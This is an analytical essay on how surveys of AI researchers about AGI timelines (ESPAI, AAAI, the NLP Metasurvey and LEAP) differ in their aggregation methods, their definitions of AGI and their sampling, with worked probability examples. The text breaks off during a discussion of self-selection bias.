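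Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one year. For HLMI alone, these would be a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. This is less memorable than "2047" but harder to mistake for a prediction that HLMI will arrive in a particular year. His preferred summary pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which moves the 50% year to 2073. He also replaces the mean with the median, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

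The 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI give better evidence that forecasts moved earlier than they do for any particular date. Both rounds used the same mix of framings, so any bias they share should largely cancel out in a comparison. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022.

### A share of people is not a probability

Each sceptic adds the same amount to AAAI's 76%, whether they give scaling a 2% or a 35% chance of producing AGI. ESPAI's average also depends on the size of each probability, so a respondent who moves from 10% to 40% raises it, even though they still think HLMI by that year is unlikely.

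The 76% in the AAAI result is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would succeed, not the probability they gave to its failing. It is compatible with a wide range of average probabilities of success. Suppose that the two sceptical answers together cover everything up to 40%, as in ESPAI's question about AI explanations. If all the sceptics gave scaling no chance and everyone else gave it 40%, the average would be about 10%. If all the sceptics gave it 40% and everyone else was certain of success, the average would be about 54%. Both are extreme cases.

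An average can also mislead by hiding what most people think. The numbers in the following example are invented, with 76 sceptics chosen to match AAAI's figure. These sceptics doubt that HLMI will arrive by 2047, and the example assumes nothing about their views on scaling.

| Invented group | People | Chance each gives to HLMI by 2047 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 76 | 40% | 30.4 points |
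| Others | 24 | 82% | 19.7 points |
| Everyone | 100 | | 50.1% |

A survey team using ESPAI's method would report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, even though 76 of the 100 people think it probably won't exist by then. For each of these 76, the personal median (the year their own curve reaches 50%) is later than 2047. A journalist who wrote that most researchers expect HLMI by 2047 would be wrong.

The opposite imbalance is also possible. If 76 people gave a 60% chance by 2047 and 24 gave 18%, the average would again be about 50%, but most people's own medians would be earlier than 2047. The average alone doesn't show which of these cases is true.

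The median of everyone's personal medians is a better guide than the average to what a typical respondent thinks. If all 76 sceptics in the table gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2055, the median would be 2055, even if the other 24 respondents became certain that HLMI was coming next year. The average takes more account of how strongly the minority disagrees, which may be useful to someone who wants a single forecast from the whole group, but it may not match anyone's opinion.

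ESPAI's anonymised responses are public, so anyone can check which case is closer to the truth. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, so at least half of that group had a personal median of 2043 or earlier. In the fixed-years group, the median probability for 2063 was 50%, so at least half had a personal median of 2063 or later. The headline date of 2047 falls between the two. When Adamczewski combined the curves by taking medians instead of means, the 50% year for HLMI was very close to 2047. He also found that the HLMI answers did not split sharply into two camps like those in the invented example.

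The real answers are therefore much less lopsided than the invented ones. Given this mix of framings, 2047 is a fair description of the middle of the group, not an early date that averaging produced from a large majority of late forecasts. But roughly half of the respondents still think HLMI will more likely than not arrive after 2047, and the table of raw answers shows that many of them gave much later dates.

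### How far to trust the forecasts

Grace and colleagues warn more strongly about the limits of their respondents' forecasting skill than the press coverage suggested. Studies of prediction have found that experts often forecast poorly even in their own subject. Respondents also disagreed so widely that only a few of them can be close to the truth. Grace and colleagues argue that if small changes in wording can shift the answers this much, even the average is not an accurate guide.

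They see some hope in the fact that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate. This works when people's errors cancel out. But averaging more people's answers would not remove an error that most respondents share, such as the framing effect, which moved a whole group's answers by years in the same direction.

Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. Of 671 asked how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073.

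Grace and colleagues still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. The team recommends weighing the survey alongside trends in AI progress, economic models, prediction markets and the judgments of professional forecasters.

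## Whether one person can hold both views

About half of ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI at least an even chance of arriving by 2047, and 76% of those who answered AAAI's question doubted that scaling would produce AGI. If both teams had surveyed the same people about the same milestone, at least a quarter of them would have held both views, because 50% and 76% together exceed 100% by 26 points. These people would contradict themselves only if the third premise were true, that someone who doubts current methods should expect AGI late.

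### Two routes to AGI

AGI can arrive by a given year in one of two ways. Either scaling turns out to be enough, or it doesn't and researchers find the missing ideas in time. A forecast for year t then depends on three credences:

- s, the credence that scaling is enough
- a, the chance that AGI arrives by year t if scaling is enough
- r, the chance that AGI arrives by year t if it takes new ideas

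The overall chance of AGI by year t is

P(t) = s × a + (1 − s) × r

Suppose a researcher puts s at 20%, which most people would describe as "unlikely". They think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 if scaling is enough and a 43% chance if it isn't. Their forecast for 2047 is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.16 + 0.344 ≈ 0.50

This researcher would be among AAAI's 76% and would also agree with ESPAI's headline date. About two-thirds of their forecast comes from the route that requires new ideas.

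Setting P(t) to 50% and solving for r gives the least confidence in new ideas that such a forecast requires:

r = (0.5 − s × a) / (1 − s)

If a stays at 80%, the minimum r is 42.5% for someone who puts s at 20%, and 48.4% for someone who puts it at 5%. Someone certain that scaling will fail needs an r of 50%, so the strength of the doubt matters surprisingly little. Whether a doubter expects AGI early or late depends mainly on r, which AAAI didn't ask about. The third premise holds only for doubters with a low r.

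The split between s and r also depends on what a researcher counts as a current approach. Someone who considers tool use and long-term memory new will have a lower s and a higher r than a colleague who counts them as current, but the two could still give the same date.

### Why 2047 is easier to accept than 2030

A 42.5% chance of success, which is modest over 24 years, would be bold over four. If the missing ideas have the same chance, h, of arriving and working each year, the chance of success within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The table shows the value of h that a doubter must assume to reach a 50% forecast.

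| Credence in scaling | Minimum r | Yearly chance, 2023 to 2047 | Yearly chance, 2023 to 2030 | Yearly chance, end of 2026 to end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.5% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 9.0% | 15.3% |

An ESPAI respondent forecasting AGI by 2047 needed to believe in a yearly chance of roughly one in forty. AI has changed a great deal in less than 24 years, so that is a modest assumption. A doubter who now forecasts AGI by 2030 needs to believe in a yearly chance of at least one in eight.

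The requirement for 2030 is probably higher than the table shows. The table optimistically assumes that AGI would have an 80% chance of arriving by then if scaling were enough. At 40%, someone who puts s at 20% needs an r of 52.5%. A new idea also takes time to develop. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT came out more than five years later. If a missing idea appeared tomorrow and took as long to develop, it would produce results in 2032.

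Some doubters do reject near dates for this reason. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out that AI models can't learn from video nearly as well as language models learn from text, although researchers have worked on the problem for years and have enough data and computing power. The essay accepts that someone will solve it eventually, but objects to forecasts that take the solution for granted. It argues that a forecaster who assumes solutions to parts of the problem might as well assume a solution to all of it. I find no flaw in this as an argument against AGI by 2030, but it is much weaker against 2047, because "eventually" could easily fall within twenty years.

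*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives an estimate close to r. It puts the chance that researchers will develop all the necessary algorithms in time at 60%. That would be enough for a 50% forecast, but r also covers everything that has to happen after the discovery. The essay multiplies the 60% by further probabilities, including 46% for a massive expansion of chip and power production and 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation. For the total to fall below 1%, the combined probability of these further steps must be less than 1.7%.

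One reader asked what the 60% covered, since later steps also allow for algorithms that take too long to work. If the essay counts the same failure twice, its total is too low. Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and success at one step can make the next much easier. For example, investors would probably pay for a lot of chips if someone had already found the right algorithms. To get an r of 42.5%, a doubter who accepts the 60% has to give the remaining steps a combined chance of about 71%, and people who agree about the science could easily disagree about that figure.

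### How dates can move while doubt stays the same

The same formula shows which changes of mind could make a doubter's date for AGI earlier, as happened with ESPAI's date between 2022 and 2023. The table uses an invented researcher who initially gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2047.

| What changes | s | a | r | Chance of AGI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
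| Scaling, if it is enough, will certainly deliver by 2047 | 20% | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| New ideas will come sooner | 20% | 80% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Scaling is more likely to be enough | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |

A critic could say that ChatGPT should not have moved the doubters' dates at all, because a better language model brings AGI no closer if language models are the wrong route. The second row partly supports this, since faster progress along a route that probably fails adds only four points to the forecast. A doubter whose date moved a long way must have changed their mind about something other than the speed of progress on language models.

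The researcher could now expect new ideas sooner. Raising r from 30% to 42.5% over 24 years requires the yearly chance to rise from about 1.5% to 2.3%, so the search for new ideas would have to move about one and a half times as fast as the researcher used to think. There are several reasons to believe it will, and none requires confidence in scaling.

Money is the simplest way the success of language models could help other approaches. That success drew investors and students into AI, and some of them end up funding or working on alternatives. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known critics of language models. In June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for his own alternative, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). Investors probably wouldn't have considered such a sum for an unproven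 approach before the boom. But the boom could also slow work on alternatives if it pulls talented people away from them. The 72% of NLP researchers who thought their field focused too much on scaling might well expect that.

The speed at which new ideas have arrived can also give doubters a reason to expect AGI sooner. Training language models to reason with reinforcement learning had shown little promise before 2023. In 2024 OpenAI made it work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of the results within months. This came too late to explain ESPAI's shift, but it is a reason for doubters to have moved their dates earlier since then. It is weaker evidence about how soon the missing ideas will arrive, because researchers find the easier ideas first, and they have struggled with learning from video for much longer.

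Current AI might also speed up research into the systems that replace it. LeCun accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which are a large part of AI research. Even if a language model never becomes AGI, it could still write the code for a system that does. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a whole wave of LEAP questions about AI speeding up AI research, which some experts think could lead to an explosion of AI capabilities. The size of the effect depends on what holds researchers back, since faster coding does little for a team that is waiting for computing power or robot trials.

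The researcher changes their mind about scaling only in the last row of the table. Their credence doubles from 20% to 40%, but both figures fall within ESPAI's range for "unlikely", so a survey could find the same share of doubters in two successive years even though most of them had become much less doubtful.

Doubters have had reasons to make this kind of change. In 2022 LeCun argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far more powerful model trained on text would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this example. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were the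 main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

Someone who doubts scaling still need not expect AGI soon. A person who always expected language models to become excellent at programming, and who thinks the hard part lies elsewhere, has learned little about the hard part from their progress. But the objection doesn't hold in general, because progress in one approach can affect the others and can show that a person's doubts were too strong. ESPAI didn't ask respondents about s or r, so nobody knows which of these changes moved its date.

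### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Barfield reported. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun sees language models as a dead end. That is a stronger view than AAAI's respondents had to hold to express doubt about scaling.

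He repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He concluded that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard.

LeCun's dates are vaguer. By early 2025 he expected AGI in "several years", and the report of his Seoul speech gives no date. Even on a loose reading, "several years" is well before 2047. He therefore seems to combine a very low s with a fairly high r. His r rests on an approach that he is building and has a financial interest in, but the two values are consistent.

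Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives much more precise dates, and they have moved in both directions.

| When he spoke | What he expected | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| August 2025 | Five to ten years, possibly the lower end | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier |
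| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The French news site 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) presents Hassabis's latest date as a marked acceleration of his timeline. The date is much earlier than the one he gave in December 2025 but close to the one he gave in January 2025. 24matins links his growing confidence partly to progress in AI agents. It also reports that he admits to using a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so a change in his public dates may not always reflect a change in his private forecast.

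In April 2026, Hassabis named several problems that stood between current systems and AGI. Models don't keep learning from experience, they lose track of long conversations, and they can solve a hard mathematical problem and then fail at elementary logic. AAAI's panel listed similar gaps, so Hassabis sees much the same shortcomings as many doubters but still expects AGI early.

Whether he doubts scaling itself is less clear. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he also described computing power as the biggest bottleneck that April, which sounds more like the view of someone who believes in scaling. This matters because his date is much easier to defend if he thinks scaling might be enough. If he puts s at 20% and a is again 80%, new ideas must succeed at a rate of about 17% a year to give an even chance of AGI within three years. If he puts s at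 50% instead, r needs to be only 20% over the three years, or about 7% a year.

### What LEAP's panel expects

Two famous researchers show that one person can hold both views, but not how common this is. LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, came closer to testing how common it is, because the same panel answered questions about both dates and obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% for the first and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

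The dates are conditional on the panel coming to agree before 2100, and multiplying by 80% removes that condition. For the two routes, the last column of the table shows the value of r that would produce each overall chance for someone who puts s at 20%. The values of a are assumptions, chosen to rise with time.

| By year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance | Assumed a | Required r |
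|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 70% | 7.5% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 90% | 27.5% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

The overall chances are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. That is about ten years later than ESPAI's 2047, although the headline dates are only three years apart. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

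Someone who firmly doubts scaling could give the median expert's answers without contradiction. Most of the 20% by 2039 could come from the possibility that scaling works, and most of the later increase from new ideas. Such a forecast is spread over many years because the person is unsure which route will work. This is consistent with LEAP's earlier waves, in which Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

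Another answer suggests that the panel distinguishes between progress in current AI and the arrival of AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. That is twenty years before the panel's median date for AGI. The experts may think AGI needs something that better programming won't supply, or that other occupations will take longer.

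The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the wave gives the dates but no results for the factors. A ranking of the factors would show whether the panel worries more about missing ideas, computing power or regulation. To test the third premise, though, the institute would have to check whether individual panelists who see missing ideas as an obstacle give later dates than those who don't. Unlike AAAI and ESPAI, it has the data for this comparison.

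### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP asked whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it will exist. An earlier question of this type, in the first wave in summer 2025, caused a dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the LEAP team first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

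Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. The critics also doubted that panelists had understood the question, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Separately, they objected that even the description of "slow" progress included household robots that could load a dishwasher.

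The team corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the team can still score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. One of the report's authors also argued that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because each main finding rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

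The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because it asks directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But it still mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(panel agrees if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(panel agrees anyway)

For example, an expert might give AGI an 85% chance of arriving before 2100, and think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it existed and wrongly announce it 25% of the time if it didn't. Their answer to LEAP would be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 80%. The difference is small here, and is probably small for most experts' estimates of the total chance by 2100.

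The format could affect the dates more. An expert who answers 2050 may expect AGI itself earlier, followed by years of argument before most of the panel accepts that it has arrived. Experts could also expect the panel to agree too early, after an impressive model that falls short of the definition. The team plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so an expert who answers 2050 has to imagine a panel that may no longer exist by then and whose members nobody has chosen.

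## What each survey meant by AGI

The two surveys that asked for dates defined their milestones, but the two that asked about scaling seem to have let respondents decide what AGI means. A researcher who doubts that scaling will produce AGI and another who expects HLMI by 2047 may therefore be thinking of quite different systems.

### Definitions for the date questions

ESPAI had two milestones that sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

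Both definitions included instructions to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist while most people still had their jobs, because employers had not yet bought the machines.

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in more detail, as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. It is compared with people's performance in 2025, so the standard stays the same even if professionals later get better at their jobs.

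A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is a higher human standard, and it doesn't mention cost. Panelists probably saw the longer definition, because the institute gives it directly after describing the question and the footnote reads like a loose summary, but the post doesn't reproduce the question itself. An expert who pictured the top human performers would have reason to give a later date than one who pictured the 90th percentile.

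| | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP's AGI, main text | LEAP's AGI, footnote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| How much of the work | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The vast majority of tasks |
| Cost | Lower than for human workers | Lower than for human workers | Up to five times that of human labor | Not mentioned |
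| Feasibility or deployment | Feasibility | Feasibility | A system on the market | A system on the market |
| Human standard | "Human workers", with no level given | "Human workers", with no level given | 90th percentile professional in 2025 | Top human performance |

ESPAI's definitions also refer to machines in the plural, so thousands of specialised machines could together meet either definition even if none of them was general. LEAP requires one system that can do all the work.

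### The surveys about scaling

Michael and colleagues let NLP researchers use their own definitions of AGI because they expected some people to object to any definition. Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority for the field, 74% agreed that recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI, compared with 37% of those who did not think it should be a priority. Part of this difference may come from definitions, since someone who finds the term meaningless has little reason to agree with either claim.

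AAAI's one-sentence summary of its 76% result mentions AGI without defining it. According to The Decoder, the field still has no formal definition of AGI or agreed tests for it, so respondents probably relied on their own ideas, which could have varied a great deal. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* calls AGI poorly defined and contentious.

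Some respondents may have thought that AGI needs a body. AAAI (2025) has a chapter on embodied AI, which describes a school of thought in which intelligence emerges from the interaction between a physical body and a real environment. Of the respondents who answered that chapter's questions, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. A researcher can consider embodiment important without requiring it for AGI, but some of these respondents would presumably not call a system AGI if it could only do desk work.

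### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best evidence that wording matters comes from ESPAI itself. In the 2023 round, the date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 75 years in 2016. Grace and colleagues assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents, so differences between the people who answered are unlikely to explain the gap.

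The dates also seem to be in the wrong order. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job too. ESPAI's definition of FAOL even calls an occupation a "task" that machines carry out. If HLMI implies FAOL, then for any year t

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The answers point the other way. In Adamczewski's tables, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years is 34.7%, and the average chance of FAOL within 20 years is 12.3%. Among respondents who gave years instead of probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. These are raw answers, so the gap doesn't come from fitting or averaging curves.

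Respondents also disagreed more sharply about FAOL than about HLMI. Adamczewski found that their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Some respondents may have treated FAOL as much the same as HLMI, while others imagined something far more distant. The curve fitting may exaggerate the split, because a steep curve puts most years close to 0% or 100%. The average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, so 2116 describes the typical respondent even less well than 2047 does.

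Readers usually see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions, and suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They haven't tested any of these explanations experimentally, but the published answers give some idea of how much each could explain.

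**The condition about science.** Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. A war could delay FAOL, so a somewhat later date for it is reasonable. But suppose the possibility of disruption were the only reason why the average chance within 20 years was 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI. If d is the chance of a disruption that prevents automation in that time, then

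34.7% × (1 − d) ≤ 12.3%

which makes d at least 65%. This is a rough estimate, because it treats all respondents as having the same d. Even so, they would have to think such a disruption nearly twice as likely as not. That is hard to believe, so the condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to forecast the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that too. Someone who has just said that one job won't be automatable until the 2100s can hardly say that machines will be able to do all jobs by 2050. The HLMI question did not follow any such forecasts.

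If this is the explanation, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered. The date for "every" job or "every" task depends on the hardest one, so a respondent who never thinks about the hardest case will tend to answer too early.

Question order doesn't explain everything, though. In a chart of the 2023 forecasts that appears to list the milestones by date, surgeon and AI researcher come after HLMI, even though respondents gave dates for these two jobs before the survey asked them to think of the last job to be automated. Truck driver and retail salesperson come before HLMI, so asking about an occupation doesn't always produce a late date.

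The word "task" suggests something short and self-contained, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, which are two of the 39 tasks that ESPAI asked about separately. A job involves months of connected work and unforeseen problems. A respondent who had only short tasks in mind could consistently expect machines to master all of them decades before they could do every job. This is conjecture, but it would explain why the gap between tasks and jobs appears even for a single job such as surgeon.

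Respondents named occupations they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories. The largest was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, media and sport (39). The building trades are not among these top five, so physical work doesn't seem to be the main reason for the late FAOL date. Long projects and difficult judgments may matter more. AI researchers, like other people, may also find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job.

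Despite the instructions, some ESPAI respondents could easily have taken "full automation of labor" (FAOL) to mean that machines have actually replaced workers, which would have pushed their dates later. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their report for RAND, where they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, contradicting ESPAI's definition. Language models drafted most of that report, with people directing and checking the work, so the mistake is only weak evidence of how ESPAI's respondents understood the question.

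The questions also differed in the periods they covered, but this can't be the main cause of the gap. In the fixed-years framing, the longest period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for FAOL, a mistake from an earlier round that the team kept for consistency. The gap is just as clear in the fixed-probabilities group, whose questions didn't include any years.

Researchers could test most of these explanations in a future survey with little extra work. They could add the condition about science to half of the FAOL questions, or ask some respondents to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

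### An imagined system for desk work

A hypothetical company sells software that does all desk work better than 95% of professionals, at half the cost of employing them. The software can explain how to wire a house, but it can't do the wiring or any other skilled manual work, even with the best robots available.

One of the tasks in ESPAI is wiring a new home. The machine gets a one-sentence description of the job and whatever information a human electrician would have, and must do the work without further help. The desk-work system can't do this, which alone rules it out as HLMI.

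The table also includes Sarma and colleagues' definition, in which AGI can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | It can't wire a house, and HLMI covers every task |
| FAOL | No | It can't replace electricians or surgeons |
| LEAP's AGI, main text | Yes | It beats the 90th percentile at non-physical work and costs less than the limit |
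| LEAP's AGI, footnote | No | The best 5% of professionals may still outperform it |
| Sarma and colleagues | Perhaps | It depends on whether desk work makes up most economically valuable work |
| AAAI and NLP Metasurvey | Depends on the respondent | Respondents probably used their own definitions |

If the system cost three times as much as a human professional, it would still be AGI under LEAP's main definition, but it would no longer meet ESPAI's standard, even for desk work. If the company kept the system for its own use, it would no longer be AGI under LEAP's definition, even though its abilities would be the same.

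A researcher might expect scaled-up language models to become this system by 2032, but think that robots able to do skilled manual work need new ideas and won't arrive until 2060. The same researcher might not call anything AGI if it lacked those manual skills.

| Question | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|
| Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? (AAAI) | Very unlikely |
| When will AGI exist? (LEAP, main text) | 2032 |
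| When will HLMI exist? (ESPAI) | 2060 |

The researcher answered the first two questions honestly and consistently. AAAI's question left room for a personal definition of AGI, and LEAP's question supplied a different one. Someone who saw only those two answers would think the researcher was confused, because the AGI that scaling is very unlikely to produce would seem to be only a few years away. The doubt about scaling and the ESPAI date of 2060 don't even appear to conflict.

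Some researchers seem to separate the effects of AI from the arrival of AGI. In the NLP Metasurvey by Michael and colleagues, 23% of respondents thought automation could plausibly transform society this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but did not think AGI should be a significant priority for their field.

### How much of the conflict comes from definitions

A stricter definition of AGI makes people more doubtful that scaling will produce it and leads them to expect it later. The imagined researcher thinks scaling is very unlikely to be enough and gives a date of 2060 if AGI must include manual work, but thinks scaling will probably be enough and gives a date of 2032 if it doesn't. Definitions therefore create a conflict only when people use a strict one for the pathway question and a looser one for the date.

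The AAAI and ESPAI results don't seem to fit this pattern. HLMI is about as strict as definitions of AGI get, since it covers every task, including physical work, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Many of AAAI's respondents probably had something easier in mind, such as matching people at most intellectual work. If so, they doubted that scaling could reach even this easier milestone, which makes ESPAI's date of 2047 harder to explain. Respondents who require more of AGI than performance, such as understanding the world as people do, would be exceptions, because they might not accept even HLMI as AGI.

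How ESPAI's respondents understood HLMI may matter more than its definition. The 69-year gap suggests that many of those who answered the HLMI question were thinking of something less demanding than its wording. If they were forecasting a machine that can do a long list of short tasks, then 2047 fits well with doubts that scaling can produce a fuller kind of AGI.

There is no clear reason to prefer 2116 as the researchers' date, although using it would almost remove the conflict, because most researchers would doubt that scaling is enough and their average forecast would put an even chance of full automation about 90 years away. Grace and colleagues compare their results with other forecasts based on judgment, whose median years at the time ranged from 2039 to 2060. The 2116 date is an outlier beside these, but most of them were about AGI or AI with transformative effects on the economy,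 neither of which necessarily involves automating every occupation.

Definitions explain much less about why the dates moved. ESPAI used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, yet the 50% dates for both milestones moved earlier, as did the 10% dates, from 2029 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2050 to 2037 for FAOL. Respondents may have understood the wording differently after ChatGPT came out, but for that to explain the earlier dates, they would have had to start reading both definitions more loosely within about fourteen months.

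Definitions also don't explain why LEAP's date is slightly later than ESPAI's. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person, so it should be much easier to reach than HLMI. LEAP does require a product on the market and sets a high human standard, but these conditions seem unlikely to add decades. Its experts also answered two and a half years after ESPAI's respondents, when AI was much more capable. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organization with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. LEAP's later date probably has more to do with who answered and how the institute asked than with its definition of AGI.

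## Whether different researchers were asked

The researchers who doubt scaling and those who give earlier dates for AGI may be different people. If the AAAI community is much more sceptical about AI than the researchers ESPAI surveyed are, most of the conflict disappears, because few researchers need to hold both views.

### How each team found its respondents

For ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), at two general AI conferences (IJCAI and AAAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed the 20,066 people whose addresses they could find. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered, a response rate of 15%. That is respectable for such a large mailing. The team cites an analysis of 199 surveys that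 would predict about 10%, and O'Donovan and colleagues heard back from only about 4% of the researchers they contacted.

AAAI's report is less clear about who was invited. In its introduction, Rossi writes that the panel wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community" and that the society's office staff prepared and delivered the survey. She doesn't say whether this community means paying members, conference attendees or everyone on a mailing list. She also doesn't say how many people were invited, so the response rate can't be calculated. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

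The NLP Metasurvey was open to anyone doing NLP research. Michael and colleagues advertised it on Twitter, on WeChat, in Slack channels and through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They also handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and sent personal invitations to 568 of the most prolific authors. About 5% of the target population responded, or 327 people. Twitter brought in 37% of them, and the team thinks it was probably one of the largest sources of bias. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

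| Survey | How people received it | Reward | Response rate | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Private link by email | $50 or an equivalent donation | 15% | Industry underrepresented |
| NLP Metasurvey | Open link, widely advertised | $10 to a charity of the respondent's choice | About 5% of the target population | 73% academia, 22% industry |
| AAAI survey | From AAAI's office staff | None mentioned | Unknown | 67% academia, 19% corporate research |

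### Who chooses to answer

Self-selection is a problem when people who take a survey think differently from people who ignore it. If r is the response rate, the error in an average is

error = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

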